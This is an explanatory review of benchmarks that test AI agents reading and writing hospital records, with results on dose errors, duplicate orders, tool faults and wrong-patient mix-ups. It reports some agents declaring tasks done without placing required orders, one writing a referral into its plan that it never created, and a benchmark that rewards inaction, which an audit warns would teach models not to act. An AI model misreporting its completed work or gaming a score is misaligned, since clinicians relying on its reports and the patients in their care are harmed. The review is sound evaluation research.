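The agents tested on FHIR-AgentBench only read the record, so their mistakes leave it unchanged and a doctor can ask again. An agent that also places orders can enter a wrong dose or a duplicate prescription, and other staff may act on it before anyone reads the agent's answer.

### Three hundred tasks in a simulated record system

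*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated record system that agents can read and write to. The system holds about 785,000 records of 100 Stanford patients on a FHIR server. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories. Half of the tasks only require the agent to look up information, such as the latest magnesium level. The other half can require a change to the record, such as documenting a blood pressure, ordering a referral to an orthopaedic surgeon, or checking the patient's potassium and ordering a replacement dose if it is low.

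The agent has at most eight turns, and in each it sends a search or write request or gives a final answer. The prompt supplies the hospital's codes, so the agent doesn't have to guess them, such as the one for potassium. Each model had one attempt per task. The table shows some of the first results, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Parameters | All tasks | Information only | Possible changes |
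|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | undisclosed | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685B | 62.7% | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | undisclosed | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 51.3% | 38.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 46.3% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 19.3% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | undisclosed | 18.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 4.0% | 8.0% | 0% |

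The five open-weight models rank in order of size, and the two small ones completed none of the tasks that could require a change. But the scores depended heavily on format. The software rejected any turn that contained anything besides the request, and Gemini 2.0 Flash broke this rule in 54% of cases. An agent also failed if it answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" instead of giving only the number. (HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.) Gemini 2.0 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, scored below the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which would be hard to explain if the benchmark mainly measured ability.

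Better tools removed most of these failures. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model of undisclosed size, structured tools so that it no longer had to write web requests itself. They also added a calculator, a tool that formats the final answer, and a prompt instructing the model to plan before any tool call. The agent completed 91% of the original tasks. GPT-4.1 was not among the first models tested, so part of the gain may come from the model.

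The score rose to 98% when the team added notes on earlier failures to the prompt. Some of these notes filled gaps in the instructions. One task is to order a new HbA1c test if the last result is more than a year old, but the instructions don't cover patients with no result. The agent placed the order inconsistently until the team added a note to treat a missing result as an old one. In another task, the agent must order potassium if the level is low and "pair this order" with a blood test the next morning. The agent ordered the blood test even when the potassium was normal. Chen and colleagues concede that a person could misread that instruction too.

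In several of the conditional tasks, the right action is to order nothing, so an agent that does nothing gets credit. Mantravadi and colleagues audited both versions of the benchmark and found that an agent could score up to 41.7% by finishing tasks without doing anything. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark would therefore teach a model not to act. Their revised version, with 508 tasks, lowers the maximum score for doing nothing to 8.9%.

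### Write requests that nobody carried out

MedAgentBench has a more basic limitation as a test of whether an agent can safely change a record, because it runs the agent's searches on the server but never sends write requests there. The software checks only that it can parse the contents of a write request, then replies that the request succeeded. A grading program inspects the contents later. Jiang and colleagues chose this design because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, and they would have had to restore it before every task if the writes were real.

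Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested what the server would have done by sending the same order to two addresses that agents had used in the benchmark. The server created the order at the address ending in `/fhir/ServiceRequest`, but returned an error and created nothing at the one ending in `/fhir/`. In the benchmark, an agent would have received the same success message for both.

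This flaw did not inflate the scores in their own tests, since none of the 251 successful runs used an address that the server would refuse. The bigger problem is that an agent that receives a false confirmation has no reason to correct the address and try again, as it could after an error. Because no order reaches the record, the benchmark also cannot detect orders that arrive twice or get lost on the way.

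### The same task, five times

Bellibatlu and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether an agent places the same order when given the same task again. They ran 50 tasks that can involve a write five times each with Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), both stored at four bits per parameter. They used temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 0.05 the model almost always picks the most likely token, while 0.7 allows considerable variation.

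The table counts tasks. A task can show a difference between orders only if the agent placed an order in at least one of the five runs.

| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

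At the higher temperature, Llama-3.1-8B never placed the same set of orders in all five runs of a task. One task was to record a blood pressure of 118/77, where 118 is the systolic pressure and 77 is the diastolic. The agent stored "118/77" under the systolic code in one run, 118 under the diastolic code in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third. In a magnesium task, the agent prescribed a gram of the drug in one run and recorded an observation instead in another.

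The benchmark's verdict often hid these differences. In 22 of Llama-3.1-8B's 43 tasks, the orders changed but the verdict stayed the same, nearly always "fail". A hospital would care about the difference between an order that never arrived and one for the wrong drug, even though both are failures. When an order was missing in some runs, the agent had usually ended normally. Of 72 such runs, 61 finished with the agent declaring the task done. (A few of the missing orders may have been correct, because some tasks require an order only under certain conditions.)

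The results provide little evidence about agents that are good at the task. Success rates were between 18% and 31%, and no agent changed what it ordered on a task it passed every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore claim only that such differences occur and that a score can fail to reflect them, not that the rates would hold for other models.

Setting the temperature to zero would not fully solve the problem on a busy server. When the server handled one request at a time, both models gave identical text at temperature zero. When it handled several together, the text varied for 4 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting, because grouping requests slightly changes the arithmetic. In the team's example, the recommended action stayed the same, but the wording changed, as did the type of shock (a dangerous failure of the circulation) named as the cause. Storing Qwen3-4B at eight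 bits instead of four did not make it consistent either. The same ten tasks still had differing orders, but the agent now left orders out instead of sending them to the wrong address.

### Six ways for a tool to fail

An agent on a real server also has to handle tools that fail. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built the MedToolFault benchmark from MedAgentBench's tasks and patients. They let the server carry out the agents' writes and deliberately introduced faults into the tools. MedGuard is a layer of ordinary code between the agent and the tools, meant to repair the damage from these faults.

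| Failure | What happens | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects the search parameter "patient", while its published description lists "subject". | It reads the description and corrects the request. |
| Temporary failure | The server returns an error that would disappear on a second attempt. | It repeats a failed read a limited number of times. |
| Old or incomplete data | The search returns an outdated reading. | It reads from the authoritative record and fetches any further pages of results. |
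| Wrong patient | The search returns another patient's records. | It checks the patient reference and searches again. |
| Conflicting sources | A temporary copy contains a preliminary value that conflicts with the final one. | It keeps only final or corrected values from the authoritative record. |
| Unclear write | The connection times out, and the agent can't tell whether the server saved the order. | It compares the record before and after the write. |

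The test set has 255 tasks, 60 of which require a change to the record. Zhan and colleagues decided in advance which faults could affect each task, giving 806 combinations of task and fault. They kept a combination in the results even if the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, so an agent couldn't improve its score by avoiding the tools.

Their main measure is safe success:

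safe success = correct answer AND every required change made AND no forbidden change

Zhan and colleagues count any forbidden change as an unsafe state, including writing to the wrong patient's record, creating a duplicate, placing an unnecessary order or placing an order with the wrong contents. An agent that leaves out a required order fails the task but does not create an unsafe state. An agent can therefore create fewer unsafe states while also completing fewer tasks, and one that never writes anything would create no unsafe states at all.

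### Results with and without faults

Zhan and colleagues tested eight models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters. They ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, which made nine configurations.

| Model | Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, with MedGuard | Gain on solvable tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 4B | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 |
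| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 8B | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 8B | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 |

Even without faults, larger models did not consistently score higher. Three models with 8 billion parameters scored from 13.3% to 87.8%. The largest model came seventh of the nine configurations, behind a 7-billion-parameter model from its own family. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 35 points, more than the difference between most of the models. In this size range, a hospital would learn more about a model's likely performance from its generation and reasoning setting than from its parameter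 count.

Tool faults can't lower an agent's score much if it already solves few tasks, so Zhan and colleagues also looked only at tasks that each configuration had solved without faults. On these, faults caused failure in 32.2% to 67.8% of evaluations. Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which scored highest without faults, fell from 87.8% over all tasks to 44.8% with faults, below Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B.

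The last column shows that MedGuard raised safe success on those solvable tasks in every configuration, by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B the estimate is based on only 34 tasks, and for Qwen2.5-14B the improvement over all tasks was not distinguishable from zero. With MedGuard, some models scored slightly higher with faults than without them. This can happen partly because the fault columns count a task once for each fault that could affect it, which gives some tasks more weight.

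### An order that may or may not exist

When an agent can't tell whether a change to the record was saved, it can't always recover by trying again. Suppose a patient's potassium is 3.2 and the hospital's rule is to order 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below 3.5. The agent correctly orders 30 units, and the server saves the order, but the connection times out before the confirmation arrives. If the agent sends the order again, the record will contain two orders, and a nurse who follows both will give the patient twice the intended dose.

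The agent would have received the same error if the server had never saved the order. In that case, sending it again is right, and doing nothing leaves the patient untreated. Nothing in the error message distinguishes the two situations. MedGuard looks for the difference in the record:

1. Before the write, it searches for equivalent orders for this patient. Here it finds none.
2. It sends the order, and the connection times out.
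3. It searches again. If exactly one new equivalent order has appeared, it treats the write as successful and does not repeat it.
4. If no new order has appeared, it sends the order once more.
5. If several have appeared, or the search itself fails, it leaves the outcome open.

In 60 trials, the server saved the order and then reported a timeout. Qwen3-8B with reasoning created 51 duplicates when a program repeated its failed requests, and five when it ran without that program or MedGuard. None of the nine configurations created a duplicate with MedGuard. But an agent can also avoid duplicates by failing to place the order at all. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini created none even without MedGuard, and they failed most of the tasks.

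The method assumes that a saved order is visible immediately and that nobody else is writing to the record. Zhan and colleagues examined what happens when each assumption fails. When the server hid a saved order from the next search, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 trials. At the fourth step, MedGuard sends the order again if its search finds nothing, which is dangerous when the order has already been saved. When another program placed an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion parameters) succeeded in 60 of 120 trials with MedGuard, compared with 3 without it. On a ward where doctors, nurses and pharmacists work in the same chart, someone else could easily place an order between the two searches.

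### When recovery makes the record less safe

MedGuard increased task success, but for some models it also increased unsafe states. Among the 202 fault trials that required a write, unsafe final states fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5-9B when MedGuard was used. They rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. They also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning.

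A likely reason is that a fault can stop a weak agent before it does harm. MedGuard gets the agent past the fault, and the agent can then place the wrong order. MedGuard checks whether the data belong to the right patient and whether an order arrived, but not whether the order was medically correct. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 13.3% of the tasks when every tool worked, so restoring its tools mostly gave it more chances to make mistakes. A hospital should therefore confirm that an agent places correct orders under normal conditions before adding software that helps it continue after a fault.

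Instructions alone were generally much less effective than MedGuard. In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave the agents a checklist for verifying the patient, the data and the outcome of each write. Ministral-3-8B's safe success under faults rose from 49.0% to 59.9% with the checklist and to 79.4% with MedGuard. For GPT-OSS-20B, the checklist made almost no difference (70.0% without it and 69.4% with it), while MedGuard raised the score to 92.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist. Showing the agents the evidence and leaving the decision to them was also less effective than MedGuard.

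In this experiment, agents with MedGuard made more tool calls but used 18% to 37% fewer tokens, because its code handled problems that the model would otherwise have had to work through in text. Three of the four models also kept their gains when Zhan and colleagues limited every agent to 12 tool calls, including MedGuard's.

MedGuard can also withhold information that an agent needs. On new tasks built from other patients' data, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's successes from 519 to 726 of 732 fault trials but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 481 to 297. Even without faults, Qwen3.5-9B's successes fell from 125 of 138 to 69. When the server rejected one of this model's searches, MedGuard replaced the detailed error with a general message that verification had failed. Like the false confirmations in MedAgentBench, this message left out what the agent needed to correct itself. The agent repeated the same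 invalid search and never placed the order. Its unsafe states fell to zero in these tasks, but that count does not include missing orders.

The MedGuard layer helped less on questions that required only reading. Zhan and colleagues tested each of 100 questions from FHIR-AgentBench with five kinds of fault. MedGuard raised the number of correct answers out of 500 from 89 to 130 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 133 to 187 for GPT-OSS-20B. With the checklist, the models got 108 and 175 right, respectively, and the difference between the checklist and MedGuard could have been due to chance.

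The largest model Zhan and colleagues tested was GPT-OSS-20B, so their results do not show whether a large proprietary model would recover better from the same faults.

### Large models on longer tasks

The best evidence on how large models handle orders comes from *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark without deliberate faults. Its 100 tasks cover 21 specialties and are adapted from cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. An agent has 14 tools: nine for searching the record, four for creating prescriptions, other orders, appointments and messages, and one for writing files. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. Each task starts with a fresh copy of the server, which carries out the agent's writes. Grading programs then check the record for the orders.

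The benchmark has 670 checkpoints, about seven per task. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint for that task, so an otherwise good answer can fail because of one missing detail. Programs grade some checkpoints by querying the server, while LLM judges grade much of the reasoning and documentation.

Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each task. The table shows some of the results from May 2026, including pass^3, the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs.

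| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open-weight) | 17.0% | 26.3% | 5.0% | 42.4 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 6.0% | 9.3% | 3.0% | 30.4 |

GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks in an average run but only 28.0% in all three. If it had had the same 46.3% chance on every task, it would have completed all three runs only about 10% of the time. The higher figure means that its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, which it could do fairly reliably. DeepSeek V4-Pro lost two thirds of its average score when it had to succeed every time. (The pass@3 figures are approximate. With three runs of 100 tasks, the usual formula can give only whole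 percentages, so Liu and colleagues must have calculated them differently.)

Errors in knowledge and reasoning were more common than errors with the tools. On average, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 19% orders, 18% documentation and 12% finding data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, they left out a required detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan.

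When these two models failed on an order, they had usually described the right order in their note but never created it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands produced too little cortisol. It retrieved the relevant records but mistook the secondary form of the disease for the primary form, and recommended a drug she did not need, which could have raised her blood pressure. Its plan also included an urgent referral to a cardiologist that it never placed, though a doctor reading the plan could reasonably have assumed it had.

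Liu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5.5's lead to closer use of the record. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote that a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine when the chart listed one. GPT-5.5 made more tool calls on the tasks where it did better, but searching more is not enough, since Kimi-K2.6 made just as many calls and completed 17.0% of the tasks. The benchmark did not directly compare large and small models because it included no small ones.

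### Records that belong to someone else

A correct and completed order still does harm if it goes into the wrong patient's chart. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* describes a test of whether agents notice such mix-ups. The agents had to copy diagnosis codes from emergency department visits into a patient's record. Each batch contained ten visits by one patient, and the agent could enter "UNKNOWN" or leave out a code if it was uncertain. The researchers altered one visit in the batch by replacing the whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the record number, or changing the patient's age.

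Six models made 1.2 million tool calls, and most of them copied the codes anyway. Detection rates are published for three models, all of undisclosed size. GPT-4.1 flagged the replaced header in 17.4% of runs and flagged none of the smaller changes. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of replaced headers and less than 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat, a later model, never identified a mismatch, although it left out a response in 12.6% of cases. Leaving out a code keeps it out of the wrong chart but does not warn anyone that two patients' records are mixed up.

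The larger of the two GPT-4.1 models did better but still missed more than four out of five complete swaps, so choosing a bigger model is a poor defence. Ordinary code can easily compare two record numbers and would catch a single changed digit every time. MedGuard similarly checks that the records it fetches belong to the patient in the agent's request. It could not catch a request for the wrong patient, because all the records it fetched would match that request.

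## Many models given the same clinical tools and records

PhysicianBench compared only large models, and most of the other experiments so far covered a few models or specially trained one of them. Four benchmarks from 2026 each tested 10 to 32 models with the same tools or patient records. They give broader evidence on whether larger models make fewer errors, although identical tools and instructions can still suit some models better than others.

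### Five tools for medical images

*MedCTA* has 107 tasks, each a question about a scan, a tissue slide, a report or a figure from a research paper. Clinicians verified every task and its answer. The agent has five tools, one each for reading the text in an image, describing a whole image, describing one region of an image, searching stored web results and doing arithmetic.

In one task, the agent has to identify the type of venous thrombosis (a blood clot in a vein) that an abdominal CT scan shows. The question does not mention any tools. In the reference solution, the agent first gets a description of the scan, then inspects the region around the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver, and finds a clot there that extends into a neighbouring vein. Reference solutions take 3.1 steps on average.

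The researchers scored several parts of the work separately, each from 0 to 100:

- For tool choice, the model sees the correct steps so far and picks the next tool. The score is the share of steps at which it picks the same tool as the reference.
- For arguments, a call earns full credit if it runs and its values are clinically appropriate, and half credit if it is usable but has a harmless flaw, such as an extra field.
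- For clinical reasoning, an LLM judge gives three scores, for whether the reasoning follows from the tool results, uses all the evidence and covers every necessary finding.
- For the final answer, the agent works alone from start to finish, and its answer must match one that the clinicians accepted.

A model that answers too early gets zero for the steps it skipped. The table shows 12 of the 18 models, with the three reasoning scores averaged.

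| Model | Parameters | Tool choice | Arguments | Clinical reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed (flagship) | 23.5 | 12.6 | 16.8 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed (flagship) | 8.8 | 0.6 | 17.6 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | undisclosed | 6.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | undisclosed | 17.3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 25.9 |
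| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 14.4 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 7.9 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7B | 14.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 11.1 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

All the open-weight models in the comparison are small. The best of them, Qwen3-8B, came within four points of the two flagships, a gap of about four tasks that could be due to chance. Most of the other small models did much worse, and larger ones did not always do better. GPT-OSS-20B, which has the most parameters of the open-weight models, came last.

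Low scores in this benchmark may reflect a poor match between the model and the software as much as a lack of ability. GPT-OSS-20B followed the required format at only 1.8% of steps, yet in Zhan and colleagues' experiment it completed 70% of its record tasks even when the tools had faults. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.6 for arguments here but made about 25 tool calls per task in PhysicianBench, so both models can evidently call tools. This benchmark required them to write each call as plain text in a fixed layout, with labelled lines for the thought, the tool and its input, but many newer models have learned a different format. Formatting or tool-interface errors occurred in 64% of all runs.

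### Correct steps without correct answers

Models that scored higher on individual steps did not reliably answer more questions correctly. Qwen3.5-9B answered fewer questions correctly than Qwen3-8B, although it chose tools better and had the best argument score of all 18 models. Mistral-7B chose the right tool more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but gave fewer than a third as many correct answers.

The same was true of individual runs. In the run-level analysis, 10.7% of all runs ended with a correct answer. The researchers must have used a narrower definition of a correct answer here, because the 18 models' final-answer scores average 18.9%. The share of correct answers was 8.6% when the first tool matched the reference, and one in 36 when at least the first two tools matched. In five runs the agent called exactly the reference sequence of tools, and all five answers were wrong.

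Choosing the right tools probably did not cause the wrong answers. Five runs are too few to support a conclusion, and the runs that matched several steps came from longer tasks, which are harder. A model can also skip the tools and answer directly from the image. Nearly all the agents stopped early, making fewer calls than the reference solution in 99% of runs.

Two further experiments help to separate the causes. In the first, software chose the reference tool at each step, and the model wrote only the arguments and the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 31.3% to 66.4%, GPT-5.4 from 31.5% to 49.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, from 21.6% to the same 49.5%. A hospital whose questions follow a few fixed patterns might therefore gain more from a fixed sequence of tools than from a larger model.

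In the second experiment, the models received the image and the question but no tools. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7%, nearly twice its score as an agent and 11 points above its score with the reference tools. MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, scored 45.8%, more than any of the 18 agents scored with tools. *MedCTA* presents its results as evidence that models know enough medicine but control tools badly. That fits the first experiment, but the second suggests that the tools themselves also limited the scores. A model that can read images may lose information by relying on a short text description of a scan.

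The thrombosis task shows how a small formatting error can lead to a serious clinical error. GPT-5.4's first tool call failed because the model added its own interpretation of the scan to the arguments. It then diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, from a scan of the abdomen. Qwen3.5-9B obtained a general description of the liver and its vessels, ran into repeated errors, and answered deep vein thrombosis, the best-known kind of clot in a vein.

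### A clinician's check of the reasoning scores

A clinician scored the reasoning of four models on 36 of the tasks, using the same three criteria as the LLM judge. The table compares the clinician's averages with the judge's, which cover all 107 tasks.

| Model | Clinician | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 13.6 |

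The clinician scored every model higher than the judge did, by 13.5 points on average, but still rated only 6.9% of the 144 runs strong. The judge and the clinician agreed on which two models were in the top half and which two were in the bottom half, but they ordered the models within each half differently. The rank correlation was 0.60, which the researchers call moderate agreement, but with only four models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 21% of the time. The two rankings were identical on whether the reasoning followed from the evidence, but their correlation was only 0.20 on whether it used all the evidence. The researchers did not compare the two sets of scores run by run, so the audit can't be used to tell how often the judge was wrong about a particular answer.

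The clinician's scores for reasoning differ more clearly by model size than the final answers do. The 95% interval is 29 to 47 for the flagship GPT-5.4 and 16 to 27 for Qwen3.5-9B, so GPT-5.4's reasoning was better by more than chance would explain.

### Ten models and a synthetic hospital

Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, tested models on invented patient records, for which the right answers are known in advance. They built each hospital visit from a medical exam question and linked visits with compatible ages and overlapping diagnoses into one patient. A language model then wrote the profiles and connected the visits into a history. The dataset has 1,268 patients with 5,602 visits. Ten physicians tried to tell five of these records from five real ones and were right 53% of the time, close to chance.

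In the main comparison, ten models received the relevant part of the chart and answered in a single turn without tools. They had to list the patient's diagnoses, summarise the chart, find the passages that bear on a diagnosis, and work out which clinical question a vaguely worded imaging order was meant to answer. The diagnosis score combines the precision and recall of the model's list, with more weight for severe conditions:

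F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows seven of the models. The mean rank covers all four tasks and a version of the summary written for a particular specialty.

| Model | Parameters | Diagnosis (F1) | Key findings omitted from summary | Unsupported findings in summary | Relevant passages among top five | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | undisclosed | 0.70 | 51% | 0.4% | 83% | 2.4 |
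| Kimi 2.5 | 1,000B (32B active) | 0.73 | 47% | 0.1% | 81% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | 0.62 | 45% | 0.1% | 82% | 4.0 |
| Mistral Large | 123B | 0.68 | 58% | 0.9% | 82% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B (37B active) | 0.66 | 60% | 0.1% | 75% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 0.29 | 62% | 0.3% | 80% | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B (17B active) | 0.54 | 60% | 0.1% | 74% | 9.4 |

The two smallest open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout, ranked last. Only Gemma 3 is small enough to run on a few local processors, and it is older than most of the others, so its low diagnosis score may not be due to size alone. Among the larger models, parameter count was a poor predictor of rank. Mistral Large is only slightly bigger than Llama 4 Scout but ranked fifth, ahead of three models with 397 to 744 billion parameters.

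Despite its weakness elsewhere, Gemma 3 found relevant passages about as well as the leading models and better than DeepSeek V3.2, which has 25 times as many parameters. A small local model might therefore be good enough to find the parts of a chart that a doctor should read, even if it can't be trusted to compile the list of diagnoses.

Unsupported findings were rare in the general summaries, at 0.9% or less for every model, but the models left out about half of the findings marked important in the answer key. The rate of unsupported findings does not count these omissions. The models with the fewest omissions were large, although omission rates varied fairly little between models. The answer key may also include more findings than a doctor would want in a summary. Seven physicians who did the same task for 13 of the patients averaged 0.05 on the summary score, while the models scored 0.39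 to 0.55. The physicians presumably wrote short summaries, and listing every finding earns more credit.

### Separating the loop from the search

An agent can do worse than a model that answers in a single turn because it fails to find the evidence, or because the repeated cycle of calls and results itself leads it astray. Park and colleagues separated these causes by testing the same models on the same 100 patients in three ways:

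1. The model receives the relevant chart and answers in a single turn.
2. An agent receives the same chart but works in a loop, with 13 tools for the record system and up to 40 actions.
3. An agent receives only the patient's identifier and has to fetch the evidence with those tools.

Two differences then measure the two causes:

loop effect = score of the agent with the chart − score of the single-turn model

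self-retrieval effect = score of the agent that fetches its evidence − score of the agent with the chart

A negative loop effect means that the model did worse in the loop with the same information. The team ran this experiment only with GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout, so there are no figures for a model that a hospital could easily run itself. The table compares GPT 5.3 with Llama 4 Scout, the smallest of the three at 109 billion parameters. Scores run from 0 to 1.

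| Task | Model | Single turn | Agent with chart | Agent that fetches | Loop effect | Self-retrieval effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | GPT 5.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| Diagnosis | Llama 4 Scout | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.89 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Summary | GPT 5.3 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Summary | Llama 4 Scout | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Finding passages | GPT 5.3 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
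| Finding passages | Llama 4 Scout | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Imaging order | GPT 5.3 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Imaging order | Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.24 | +0.04 |

Outside diagnosis, the loop lowered all three models' scores on every task, while having to fetch the evidence usually made little further difference. On imaging orders, the loop lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by 0.24 points but hardly affected GPT 5.3 or Mistral Large. Park and colleagues suggest that smaller models cope less well with the growing history of calls and results. That is plausible, but Mistral Large has only 14 billion more total parameters than Llama 4 Scout, so total size can hardly explain the difference between them. The number of active parameters or the models' training may matter more.

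Part of the loop effect comes from agents that never finished, because the team gave zero to any session without a readable answer. Failed sessions used an average of 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones. The loop effect therefore combines missing answers, which a doctor would notice, with wrong answers, which could pass unnoticed.

Diagnosis is the exception, since all three models did best when they fetched the evidence themselves. The researchers attribute this to the diagnoses being spread over several visits, which an agent can search selectively. This does not fully explain why Llama 4 Scout improved by 0.24 in the loop when it had already been given the chart, or why it outscored GPT 5.3. Later notes in these records list diagnoses from earlier visits, so an agent that checks the right section may be able to copy much of the answer.

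These results favour simpler software for hospitals when the relevant part of the record is predictable. A program can collect those documents and pass them to the model once. A tool-calling loop is more useful when most of the work is finding and combining the evidence.

### Sound care plans in badly formatted notes

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from 12 families as doctors in simulated online consultations. Another language model plays the patient, following a script with the facts of the case and a list of concerns to raise. During the consultation, the model being tested can use ten tools to open the patient's documents, send questionnaires, and record prescriptions, referrals and follow-up plans. Afterwards it writes a clinical note and closes the case.

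The evaluation has three parts. Clinical decisions cover the diagnosis, tests, medication, procedures, referral and follow-up. Consultation quality includes whether the agent addressed the patient's concerns and stated medical facts correctly. For tool use, the agent has to make every necessary call and no inappropriate ones, enter data that match the conversation, write the note in the required format, and finish without an error message from any tool. A consultation passes a part only if it meets every applicable criterion, and passes overall only if it passes all three parts.

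The table shows results for the 579 public cases, some of which include images. The two Claude models ran at their highest reasoning setting, Qwen3.8-27B at the second highest that the benchmark used, and the rest at "high".

| Model | Clinical decisions | Consultation quality | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30.2% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.5% | 87.1% | 67.0% | 21.1% |
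| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.6% | 78.9% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.6% | 66.1% | 27.1% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 78.2% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 43.1% | 36.9% | 4.6% | 0.4% |

Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max were among the best at clinical decisions, just behind MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, but passed very few consultations overall. The next table shows which parts of tool use they failed.

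| Model | Appropriate calls | Data agree with the conversation | Note in the required format | No tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 95% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 99% | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64% | 94% | 28% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68% | 94% | 37% | 97% |
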